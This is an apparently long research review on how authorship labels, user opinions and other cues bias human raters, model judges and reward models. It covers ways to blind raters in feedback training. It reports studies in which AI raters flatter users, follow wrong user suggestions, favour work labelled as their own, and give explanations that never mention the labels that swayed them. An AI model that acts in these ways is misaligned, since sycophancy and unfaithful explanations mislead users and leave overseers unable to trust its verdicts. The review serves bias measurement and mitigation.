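Comments with a fallacy averaged 2.40 without a label, 2.53 with an AI label and 3.35 with a human label. The true label, "human with AI assistance", had about the same effect as the human label (3.37). Sound comments averaged 3.84 and scored about the same under every label. In this experiment the AI label did little harm, but the human label made readers miss bad reasoning. Readers rated sound comments about 1.4 points above fallacious ones when they saw no label, but only about 0.5 points above when they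 thought a person had written them. They also finished about three minutes sooner when they thought the author was human, which suggests that they were reading less carefully.

Most label experiments can't compare the effect of the label with that of the real author. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that they usually keep the true source constant, often by using only human-made work. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) avoided this by using both human and AI texts and sometimes swapping the labels.

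The study used English translations of 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which of the two versions better fitted the named style.

| Labels shown | People choosing GPT-4's version | Models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
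| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The effect can be put on the reward scale used in feedback training, where a gap of 1 means that raters choose the better response about 73% of the time. Swapping the labels multiplied the odds of choosing GPT-4's version by 1.75 for people and 4.21 for models. A swap takes the human label from one text and gives it to the other, so it counts the advantage twice. Half the natural logarithm of each figure gives the advantage of a human label over an AI label:

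```
people:  ln(1.75) / 2 = 0.28
models:  ln(4.21) / 2 = 0.72
```

If two texts are equally good, we would expect people to choose the one labeled as human-written about 57% of the time, and models to choose it about 67% of the time.

The figure for people may include some prestige bias, because the labels named Queneau and GPT-4. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plainer labels ("Human-authored" and "AI-authored") and got similar results, but only with models. People also took longer to decide without labels, about 116 seconds compared with about 90. As in the experiment on fallacies, people seem to have read less when they had a label.

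### Models with the same labels

All 13 models favored texts labeled as human-written, each more strongly than people did on average. The bias was weakest in Llama 4 Maverick and strongest in GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest of the models. In a second experiment, 14 models compared texts written by each of the 14 with Queneau's. They chose the AI version 39.9% of the time when the labels were correct and 65.7% when they were swapped, so the bias doesn't depend on something specific to GPT-4's writing.

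Somewhat surprisingly, language models rate writing lower when told that a language model wrote it. Haverals and Martin suspect that feedback training taught the models to defer to people, and that the models' training text often mentions AI alongside criticism. Neither experiment tests these explanations.

*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that both people and model raters trusted the same content more when it was labelled as human-written. But the three models that Nahar and colleagues tested on fallacies (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) gave similar ratings whatever the label. After correction for multiple comparisons, their ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels.

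The format may explain part of this conflict. The models in the Queneau experiment saw two texts with opposite labels side by side, which encourages comparing authors. Those in the fallacy experiment saw one comment at a time. People show a similar effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles in which an AI label lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles.

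The task probably matters too, because a label has more room to influence a judgment of taste, such as which passage is better Cockney, than a judgment about whether an argument contains a fallacy. One of Queneau's exercises seems to be an exception, because it has a strict rule that the letter "e" must not appear. GPT-4's attempt contained nine, yet models still chose it 64% of the time when it was labeled as human-written, compared with 29% when it was labeled as GPT-4's. But language models are notoriously bad at counting letters, so they may have judged this exercise by taste as well.

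### "Your own selection"

Work can also be labelled as the rating model's own. Researchers have long suspected that model raters favour their own writing, but this is hard to establish with ordinary text, since a model may recognise its style or prefer its own answer because it is better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of recognisable style by using a task that involves no writing.

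In one experiment, ten models chose from the same pool of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times. Nobody wrote the story, and the sentences were the same for every model, so the wording couldn't reveal which model had chosen them. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the most similar others still identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

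The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities: originality, coherence, whether the parts depended on each other, and whether the story was worth telling. At first the selections had no labels. Seven of the ten models scored their own selections higher on average than the others, and Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points.

Nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best, so this is weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks. If the others put Kimi's work a full point above average, Kimi's own opinion of it is hardly biased. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a model that allowed for how good each selector's choices were and how generous each judge was. With all ten judges included, the average self-preference was still 0.18 points (95% interval 0.13 to 0.23), the same as the simple average of their gaps.

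Two of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave nearly everything the same few scores. Such a judge can appear to favour itself without doing so, because if its own selections are weak, it will score them higher than the other judges do. When Chae and colleagues left these two out, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

Leaving out judges after seeing their scores can make a result look clearer than it is. A second analysis kept all ten and allowed self-preference to vary between judges. The average was still 0.18, but the interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44, so it was no longer statistically significant. The standard deviation between judges was 0.41 points, more than twice the average. These models therefore show no clear shared tendency to favour their own work, though some may well favour it while others mark it down.

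In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues added labels. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of selections, one by that judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. The judge then scored every selection six more times, three times introduced as "your own selection" and three times as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

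The true source made almost no difference. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 when the label was true and 4.91 when it was false. With the other label, the judge's own work averaged 4.50 and other models' work averaged 4.48. The label alone therefore changed the average score by about 0.43 points. The table gives each judge's results, and its last two columns show the changes from that judge's scores without labels.

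| Judge | Own minus others' selections, no labels | Change when told "your own" | Change when told "another language model" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 |
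| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

All ten judges scored work higher when it was labeled "your own" than when it was labeled "another language model". On average, about a third of the gap came from raising scores for work labeled as their own and two thirds from lowering scores for work labeled as another model's. Even Grok and the smaller Qwen model, which had rated their own selections well below average when they didn't know whose they were, gave higher scores to work labeled as their own.

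Neither label named a model, so a model's reputation can't explain the effect. When labels do name a model, its reputation may also affect scores. Chae and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, no matter which of three commercial models was judging.

The effect is smaller on more ordinary work. Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 90 research proposals by the same ten models, after another model rewrote them in a uniform style. On a scale of 1 to 10, the "your own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. It is unclear why the label lowered feasibility scores, but perhaps more exciting ideas seem harder to carry out.

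An authorship label, like a recognisable style, matters little in ordinary feedback training, where both responses come from the same model. It matters more when a model reviews and revises its own drafts, because the instructions often say whose draft it is. Developers can easily remove that statement, but this may not be enough, because a model reading a full draft may recognise its own style. The story task was designed to prevent such recognition.

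### Labels that raters don't mention

Asking raters to explain their verdicts might reveal this kind of bias. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether the explanations mention the labels. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pick the better response in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and give a reason for each choice. After each pair they added invented statements about where the responses came from, and then swapped the statements.

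GPT-4o chose the first answer to a factual question 72% of the time when it was labeled as from 2025 and the second as from 1950, but 42% of the time when the dates were reversed. So at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed, and possibly more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. "Expert" and "unknown" labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. For stories, "human" and "language model" labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 16 points and Gemini's by 22. Some of the other shifts were only 4 to 7 points, which could be chance with 100 pairs.

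None of the written reasons mentioned a label. The models praised clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six models and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows the results for stories. Each cell gives the shift towards the first label in percentage points, followed by the share of written reasons that mentioned the label.

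| Model rater | New over old | Educated over uneducated | Human over language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) | 16 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1%) | 19 (3%) | 7 (0%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0%) | 35 (6.5%) | 45 (1.5%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 (5%) | 74 (13%) | 25 (0%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) | 25 (0%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) | 11 (0%) |

These are older models, and Claude 3 Haiku's largest shifts are so big that it was hardly judging the stories. Gender labels moved no model by more than 6 points, and ethnicity labels had small and inconsistent effects. Developers may have trained models not to discriminate by gender or ethnicity, which would explain why education and age still mattered.

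Some of this sensitivity is defensible. A science answer from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right, so a rater who can't check the facts has some reason to use the label. An unbiased reviewer makes the same kind of inference from a university's name. The sensitivity is harder to defend for stories, where the average shift was larger (23 points, compared with 18 for factual answers) and models mentioned the labels less often (2% compared with 10%).

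When judging factual answers, two models often mentioned the author's education, Qwen in 76% of its reasons and Gemma in 58%. But mentioning a label doesn't reliably show that it influenced the choice. Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons and Gemma in 25%, yet swapping that label moved Qwen's choices by only 3 points and Gemma's by 0.

A rater's explanation, even a sincere one, is a poor test of whether the label influenced the verdict. In these experiments the model gave its verdict first and its reason afterwards, so the reason only had to fit a choice already made. The label can also affect how the rater sees the text. Haverals and Martin compared what the same model wrote about the same two passages with correct and swapped labels. For the Cockney exercise, Mistral Medium 3 called GPT-4's version "standard English with occasional slang" when it was labelled as AI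 and "more natural and less forced" when it was labelled as human. Both comments are about the dialect, so someone who read only one of them would have no reason to suspect the label.

The labels reversed the verdict in 1,899 of 5,846 such comparisons, or about a third. In 96% of those reversals, at least one argument also switched sides, so that the same consideration now favoured the other passage. Arguments about whether a text had followed the rules switched sides in 30% of the comparisons where they came up both times, and arguments about clarity did so in 9%.

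A rater's explanation describes only the judgement it made, not the one it would have made with another label, so the explanation can't show how much the label influenced the rater. Measuring that influence requires both judgements, and getting the second is practical with a model but not with a person.

### How labels compare with length and formatting

Hiding a label helps more if the label influences raters more than what remains visible does. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a benchmark of twelve biases that allows a partial comparison of these influences. They took pairs of responses that people had already ranked and altered each pair or its presentation to favour the worse response, for example by making that response longer. They then counted how many of a rater's correct verdicts became wrong.

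They tested eleven language models as raters and seven reward models. These are simple averages of the published rates:

| What the researchers changed | Language models | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| The worse response is longer | 39% | 25% |
| The worse response has more attractive formatting | 34% | 36% |
| A note says that most people prefer the worse response | 25% | not tested |
| The worse response comes first | 25% | not tested |
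| The better response opens by stating the author's race | 24% | 32% |
| The worse response cites authorities | 22% | 8% |
| The better response opens by stating the author's gender | 18% | 26% |

The benchmark doesn't test human, AI or expert labels. The opening statement of race or gender only loosely resembles a label. "I am a woman" is a slightly odd way to begin an answer to a maths question, and a rater might reasonably mark the answer down for that. In experiments by Marioriyad and colleagues, gender labels placed outside the response had almost no effect, so the oddity may account for much of these two rates.

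The rates also include some noise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones, but it also changed 291 wrong ones to correct ones, so something other than the bias must have caused many of those changes. GPT-3.5 Turbo's figures, 1,087 and 118, are much clearer evidence of bias.

With those cautions, the share of verdicts that changed when Haverals and Martin swapped labels, one third, is in the same range as the rates for length and formatting. The tasks differ too much to rank these biases more closely, but it seems safe to conclude that a rater without labels still has biases about as large as the one that was removed.

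There may be many more than twelve biases. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, had one model search automatically for the biases of seven small model raters and found between 14 and 48 in each, including a bias toward novelty. They counted anything that raised the rater's error rate at all, so some of these are probably chance findings.

Developers can't hide length or formatting from a rater, but they can train it to resist them. Zhou and colleagues did this by adding wrong answers with attractive features to the training data. The biases then overturned 12% of one reward model's correct verdicts, compared with 33% after ordinary training. The retrained model was also right more often when an attractive feature pointed to the wrong answer (80.5%) than on the original pairs (75.5%). It may therefore have learned to treat length and polish as signs of a bad answer, which would be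 a bias in the other direction.

### Leaderboards that hide the names

Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena evaluate AI blindly on a large scale, showing users the models' names only after they vote. Voters who saw the names first could favour a company they like. If a famous name swayed voters as much as the human label swayed Haverals and Martin's participants, a model with that name would win 57% of its matchups against an equally good rival.

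The votes go into the same kind of formula that developers use to train reward models, so any preference that voters share raises the scores of the models that satisfy it. Hiding the models' names does not remove a preference for long answers with headings and bullet points.

One remedy is to estimate the effect of length from the votes and subtract it:

```
log-odds that A beats B = (score of A - score of B)
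                        + c × (length of A - length of B)
```

If longer responses tend to win even after allowing for which models wrote them, c is positive, and the scores then describe contests between responses of equal length. The votes alone don't show why longer responses won. If voters were merely impressed by length, the adjustment improves the scores, but if longer responses won because they contained more of what the user needed, it takes away credit they deserved.

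Blind voting also can't protect a leaderboard from decisions made outside the vote. Suppose a developer privately enters ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score. If chance gives each score a standard error of 5 points, the published score will be nearly 8 points too high on average, even with blind voting. An orchestra would have the same problem if one candidate could play behind the screen ten times under different numbers. The remedy is a rule about entries, such as one that requires publishing every version's score or retesting the winner with new votes.

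## Hiding the user's side or opinion from the rater

Human raters, reward models and language models tend to favour responses that agree with the user. This tendency was almost absent in one large set of human choices, but it affected more than half of the verdicts tested in two reward models. In the one study that compared the two approaches, hiding the user's side worked better than telling a model to ignore it. But nobody seems to have hidden users' opinions from raters and then trained a model on the ratings.

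### Human raters

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 described each pair using 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, and the researchers fitted a model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. All else equal, a single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. The crowdworkers also favoured more truthful responses.

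A response that would otherwise win half the time would therefore win up to about 56% of the time, a reward gap of 0.24. That is much less than in the invented pendulum example, where the user's belief moved the gap by 1 or 2. But this is an average over ordinary conversations, and in many of them the user probably had no mistaken belief to flatter.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, researchers at Meta later separated deserved from undeserved agreement. They used a language model to grade how far each response sided with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They examined HH-RLHF, votes by Chatbot Arena's users, and Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. When two responses differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

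The next table breaks this down by the kind of claim the user made. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons won by the more agreeable response minus the percentage won by the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
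| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

The Meta team concludes that these data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. That seems right for the averages. Raters should prefer agreement when the user is correct, and in Community Alignment they slightly preferred responses that pushed back on invalid moral claims. Chatbot Arena's voters did the opposite, though some cells may contain little more than 100 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of about 13 points. The team also notes that a model could learn to agree in general from data in which most of the agreement was deserved.

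Arena's voters are the users who wrote the prompts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that people reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt, because someone who holds a misconception will mistake agreement for accuracy. They didn't test this. The 23.4 in the table fits the conjecture but can't confirm it, because the datasets differ in too many other ways.

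Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and asked third-party crowdworkers to compare two replies to a user who believed one of them. One reply explained the mistake, and the other argued convincingly that the user was right. The crowdworkers, who had no internet access, tended to prefer the truthful reply, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Hiding the user's belief might not have helped them much, because the false reply's argument would be just as persuasive to someone who didn't know what the user thought.

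None of this work compares raters who can see the user's opinion with raters who can't. Such an experiment would parallel the peer-review trials and be easy to run, since one group could read each prompt with the opinion deleted.

### Reward models that hear a suggestion

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison on reward models. They took questions on maths, general knowledge and common sense, and kept those on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and had the model score the options again.

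| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

All of these verdicts were correct without the suggestion. The AllenAI model is the clearest case of deference, because it nearly always follows a correct suggestion and usually follows a wrong one. DeBERTa, the oldest model, is harder to interpret. It switched away from the correct answer 40% of the time even when the user endorsed that answer, so any change to the prompt may make it less accurate.

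The test leaves out questions the reward model would have got wrong by itself, where a user's suggestion could help. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly by itself. Even if it always followed a correct suggestion on the other 20%, seeing users' suggestions would make the AllenAI model more accurate only if users were right more than about 70% of the time. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, which is less easily swayed, the threshold would be about 53%.

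Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias inside the reward models by finding and deleting a direction in their internal activity that corresponded to agreeing with the user. This worked for simpler biases such as length, but it couldn't reduce deference to wrong suggestions without also reducing deference to right ones or causing other problems. Deleting the suggestion from the prompt also removes right suggestions along with wrong ones, but it doesn't affect the reward model's other judgements.

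Shapira and colleagues studied longer answers. For each prompt containing a user's false belief, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts.

Their theory describes how training magnifies such a gap. In the simplest case, where every agreeing response earns the same reward and every correcting response earns another, the result is:

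```
odds of agreeing after training
    = odds before training × e^(strength of training × reward gap)
```

If a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 0.25. With a reward gap of 1 and a training strength of 1, those odds rise to 0.68, or about 40% agreement. At a strength of 2, the model agrees 65% of the time. A model that started at 1% would reach only about 7% at that strength, so a model that rarely agrees before training is better protected.

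The average reward gap can favour one kind of response even when raters choose the other more often. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing is plainly absurd. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds, which determine the average reward gap, are about −0.09, slightly in favour of correction.

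To test the direction of the effect, Shapira and colleagues had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the selected one more sycophantic when the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic when it favoured correction. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues had found similarly mixed results with the reward model behind Claude 2. Some kinds of sycophancy rose during training, while selecting the best of several responses reduced others.

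### Model raters and what they are told to reward

The benchmark by Zhou and colleagues covers twelve biases, including one toward agreeable wording. They rewrote pairs of responses so that only the worse one agreed with or flattered the user. This overturned 8% of the correct verdicts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 50% of those by Auto-J-13B, a model trained specifically for judging. The average was 28% across the language models and 16% across the reward models.

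Developers can also ask for agreement without meaning to. In another experiment in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Claude Opus wrote marking instructions for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user was wrong about the facts.

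The researchers then trained versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on ratings that followed these instructions, and other versions on ratings that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained towards the 20 values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for the models trained towards the opposite values. The rate was higher for all 20 values. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 values chosen at random gave mixed results, so the experiment doesn't show how often this effect occurs in practice.

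A rater can't reward a response for validating the user's views without knowing what they are. Hiding those views would therefore make it harder for the rater to follow instructions to reward validation, and would also reduce any tendency it has to do so without being told.

### Sixty disputes, told from both sides

Christian and Mazor isolated the effect of telling a model which side the user is on. They wrote 60 disputes over things such as an overhanging tree, an inheritance or a roommate who leaves dishes to soak. For each, they started with a set of facts and wrote an account from each party's point of view. Every prompt contained both accounts in full and asked the model to choose a side in one word, "You" or "Them".

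One study presented each dispute four ways, varying which account was the user's and which came first, for 240 prompts in total. Averaging over the two orders left only the effect of the labels "my side" and "their side". This is a much cleaner comparison than giving a model only the user's account. *Don't Blame The Preferences* uses a rougher version of the idea, a benchmark that counts a model as sycophantic if it absolves both people when each in turn presents the same conflict.

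Christian and Mazor measured preferences in logits, meaning the natural logarithm of the odds of one answer over another. A logit of 0 means even odds, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Reward gaps in feedback training are on the same scale.

Moving the "my side" label from one party to the other shifted GPT-4.1 by an average of 9.3 logits towards the user, and Qwen2.5-7B by 16.1. In an evenly balanced dispute, a shift of 9.3 would mean that GPT-4.1 had about a 99% chance of siding with a party when that party was the user, and a 1% chance when it was the opponent. GPT-4.1's true shift may be slightly larger, because OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most likely words, and the researchers used a cautious estimate when one of the answers wasn't among them.

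An average in logits doesn't show how many verdicts changed. If one party is clearly in the right, a model may side with that party under either label but become far less certain when the label moves. The effect varied widely between disputes. Qwen leaned towards the user in all 60, but GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them. The published standard error implies that GPT-4.1's shifts had a standard deviation of about 8 logits. Christian and Mazor argue that these opposite errors shouldn't cancel, because favouring one user doesn't help another whom the model treats unfairly.

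### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The easiest remedy is to ask the model to disregard who the user is. Christian and Mazor tried three instructions: don't be sycophantic, ignore the fact that one party is the user, and answer as if you didn't know which party was the user. Qwen's shift stayed above 11 logits with all three. The second and third reduced GPT-4.1's shift to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits.

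Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it overcorrect, shifting its judgments against the user by an average of 5.9 logits. In an evenly balanced dispute, a party would have about a 5% chance of getting the model's support as the user and a 95% chance as the user's opponent. A developer who checked only whether the model had stopped favouring users might have counted this as a success.

A similar test on race and gender used 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or give someone a promotion. Each scenario appeared with every combination of two genders and four races, and once with no race or gender given, using "they" for the person. This last version showed the model's truly blind answer. Both models favoured Black candidates on average, and Qwen also favoured women.

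The table shows how far the models' answers were from their blind ones, as an average absolute difference in logits.

| What the model was asked to do | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, with no further instruction | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Not discriminate | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Say what it would have decided without knowing them | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| Consider only a redacted copy, after seeing the original | 7.3 | 3.8 |

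Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, and the most direct instruction to give the blind answer moved them furthest. But the instructions mostly reduced the differences between groups, and with the redacted copy those differences were no longer statistically significant.

These results are compatible because a model can treat groups equally while giving everyone the wrong answer. Suppose its blind answer is 0 logits, a 50% chance of approval. If it gives +1 to one group and −1 to another, each is 1 away from the blind answer. If an instruction then makes it give +5 to both, the groups are equal, but each is now 5 away from the blind answer, with a more than 99% chance of approval. Something like this happened with GPT-4.1, which became more likely to say yes after reading the redacted copy.

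Some of the extra distance may come from the wording. Asking a model what it would have decided in other circumstances might produce a different answer from asking what it decides, even if race and gender had never appeared. A fairer baseline would come from asking the same hypothetical question of a model that had seen only the redacted scenario.

People are also bad at setting aside what they know. Christian and Mazor cite research on hindsight bias, in which people who have learned a fact misjudge what they would have thought without it, even when they are warned about it. An orchestra that took down its screen and asked jurors to ignore the player's sex would rely on an ability people seem to lack.

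Instructions can sometimes help. Sharma and colleagues added an exchange before each conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed, and Claude 2's reward model then selected less sycophantic responses. A rater may find it easier to look for truthful answers than to imagine not knowing something.

### Asking a copy that never saw it

Developers can blind a language model by sending a redacted prompt to a fresh copy of it, so the model doesn't have to imagine being blind. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool for sending such prompts themselves. On the race and gender questions, GPT-4.1 used the tool 24% of the time when told to ignore the person's race or gender and 35% when asked what it would have decided without that information. Its redacted prompts never stated the person's race or gender, but 33% of them with the first instruction and 18% with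 the second still included pronouns such as "he" or "she".

The tool worked less well for the disputes. Qwen almost never used it. GPT-4.1 used it more often, but both tended to leave out information that the copy needed.

The researchers therefore wrote the redacted prompts themselves and showed each model its blind copy's answer. On race and gender, both models overwhelmingly followed that answer. This brought their answers closer to the blind ones than any of the instructions alone had, and they no longer significantly favoured any group.

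GPT-4.1 deferred to its copy in 79% of the disputes. The rate was 83% when the copy had sided with the user and 76% when it hadn't. The copy's verdict can't depend on who the user is, so it favours the user half the time across the balanced set of prompts. GPT-4.1 would therefore side with the user in about 53 or 54 disputes out of 100, compared with 50 for an even-handed judge. The remaining bias was statistically significant, but far smaller than with instructions alone.

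Christian and Mazor take the uneven deference to mean that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they saw the blind verdict and still overrode it in the user's favour. But GPT-4.1 also overrode 17% of the verdicts that favoured the user, so much of its disagreement wasn't an attempt to please the user. The extra overrides in the user's favour may come from the same leaning that shaped its first impression of the dispute, and the experiment doesn't show that the model recognised this leaning as a bias.

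Success here also means matching the blind answer, so a model can succeed by repeating its copy's verdict. Neither test had a correct answer, so they don't show that the blind decisions were better. The case for the blind answer is still strong for the disputes, because both accounts remained in the prompt and the label was not evidence of who was right.

A developer who wants the blind copy's verdict has little reason to let the informed model overrule it. Consulting a copy makes more sense when the informed model is also needed for something else, such as explaining the decision to the user.

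### Newer models, and ratings used for training

GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B are now well behind the best models, and there seems to be no published replication of the dispute experiment on newer ones. The experiment also required a one-word answer, so the models couldn't say that both parties have a point, as a sensible adviser often would.

Another limit is that the models were advising the user, while a model rater reports to a developer. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) has a model first judge a person's post as an outsider and then reply to that person, on the assumption that there is less pressure to please when the person isn't the one reading. If so, a rater might lean towards the user less than GPT-4.1 did. But the pressure doesn't disappear, since the reward models that followed users' wrong suggestions weren't talking to anyone.

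Newer models can still be swayed by a user's opinion. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a user who shares a post by someone who doesn't tip when picking up food, and asks whether the poster is in the wrong. Qwen3.6-27B answered no in 14 of 15 attempts. When the user added that they thought the poster was in the wrong, it answered yes in 4 of 5. The example illustrates a case that met the researchers' definition of sycophancy, so it doesn't show how often a user's opinion changes the answer.

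The Meta team gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, messages designed to draw out undeserved agreement. The rate of such agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The models could see the user's claim with or without the profile, so these increases came from knowing more about the user. A developer who deletes a user's opinion but leaves the profile may therefore remove only some of the undeserved agreement.

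If models defer to other sources as readily as to the user, hiding only the user's opinions would leave a rater exposed to every other mistaken claim in the prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a test of this using GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models. The researchers take questions that a model answers correctly, add a statement endorsing a wrong option, and attribute it either to the user or to another source. They also vary whether the user will see the answer. A model that is trying to please the user should behave differently when the user won't see the answer, while one that treats the statement as evidence has no reason to.

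The closest thing to training on opinion-blind ratings is an experiment by Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) in *From Constitutions to Control*. They turned Anthropic's published principles for Claude into 329 marking criteria. To rate sycophancy, they deleted the user's opinion from the prompt and had the model write new responses. A model rater, which could see the opinion, then judged whether the original response differed in substance from the new ones.

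Gaebler and colleagues fitted a reward to a model's own preferences and found that it encouraged sycophancy. They changed the reward to penalise sycophancy, picked the highest-scoring response to each prompt, and trained three mid-sized models on those responses. The models became much less sensitive to users' opinions, even on topics left out of training.

This method lets the rater see the user's opinion, so it doesn't matter if a response reveals it. It could also allow the useful paragraph in the pendulum example, because a response can explain the user's particular mistake without changing its answer. But it requires extra responses for every prompt, and it doesn't show what ordinary raters would do if they couldn't see the user's opinion.

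## Designing a blind rating step for feedback training

A developer could hide a user's opinion at several points between the prompt and the reward model, and each has its own weakness. No published experiment has trained a model on opinion-blind ratings. The closest evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from work that dealt with other facts, such as race and gender, or changed the model being trained instead of the rater.

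The pendulum prompt can illustrate all of them. Response A corrects the user's belief that heavy pendulums swing faster, and response B compliments the user and agrees.

### Deleting the opinion from the prompt and the response

In the simplest design, the rater sees only the question about the bob and the two responses. Nobody can edit millions of prompts by hand, so a language model would have to find the opinions, and it would need a rule for what to delete. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) make a useful distinction between evidence and pressure, which includes claims of authority, emotional investment and persistence. The model should keep "I timed both and the heavy one was quicker" because it is evidence, and delete "As a physics teacher, I'm sure of this" because it is a claim of authority.

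A gentler version keeps the belief but attributes it to other people instead of the user. The rater reads that some people think heavy pendulums swing faster, and can then see why a response might spend a paragraph on that mistake. Kim and Khashabi (2025) found in *Challenging the Evaluator* that models endorse a counterargument more readily when a user makes it in a follow-up message than when they see both positions side by side, which gives some reason to expect the rewording to help. That experiment didn't produce ratings for training, so the rewording is also untested as a rating step. It still looks like a better default for misconceptions than deleting the belief, because deletion hides why the paragraph is useful.

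Neither version changes response B, whose opening compliment reveals what the user thinks. A developer could also edit the response, leaving only the claim that heavy bobs go a little faster. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific tasks, uses this kind of editing to hide which model is being judged. It removes company and model names from everything the judges see, and withholds the cost per token because that could identify the company. It leaves writing style in place and treats the effect of style as something to measure.

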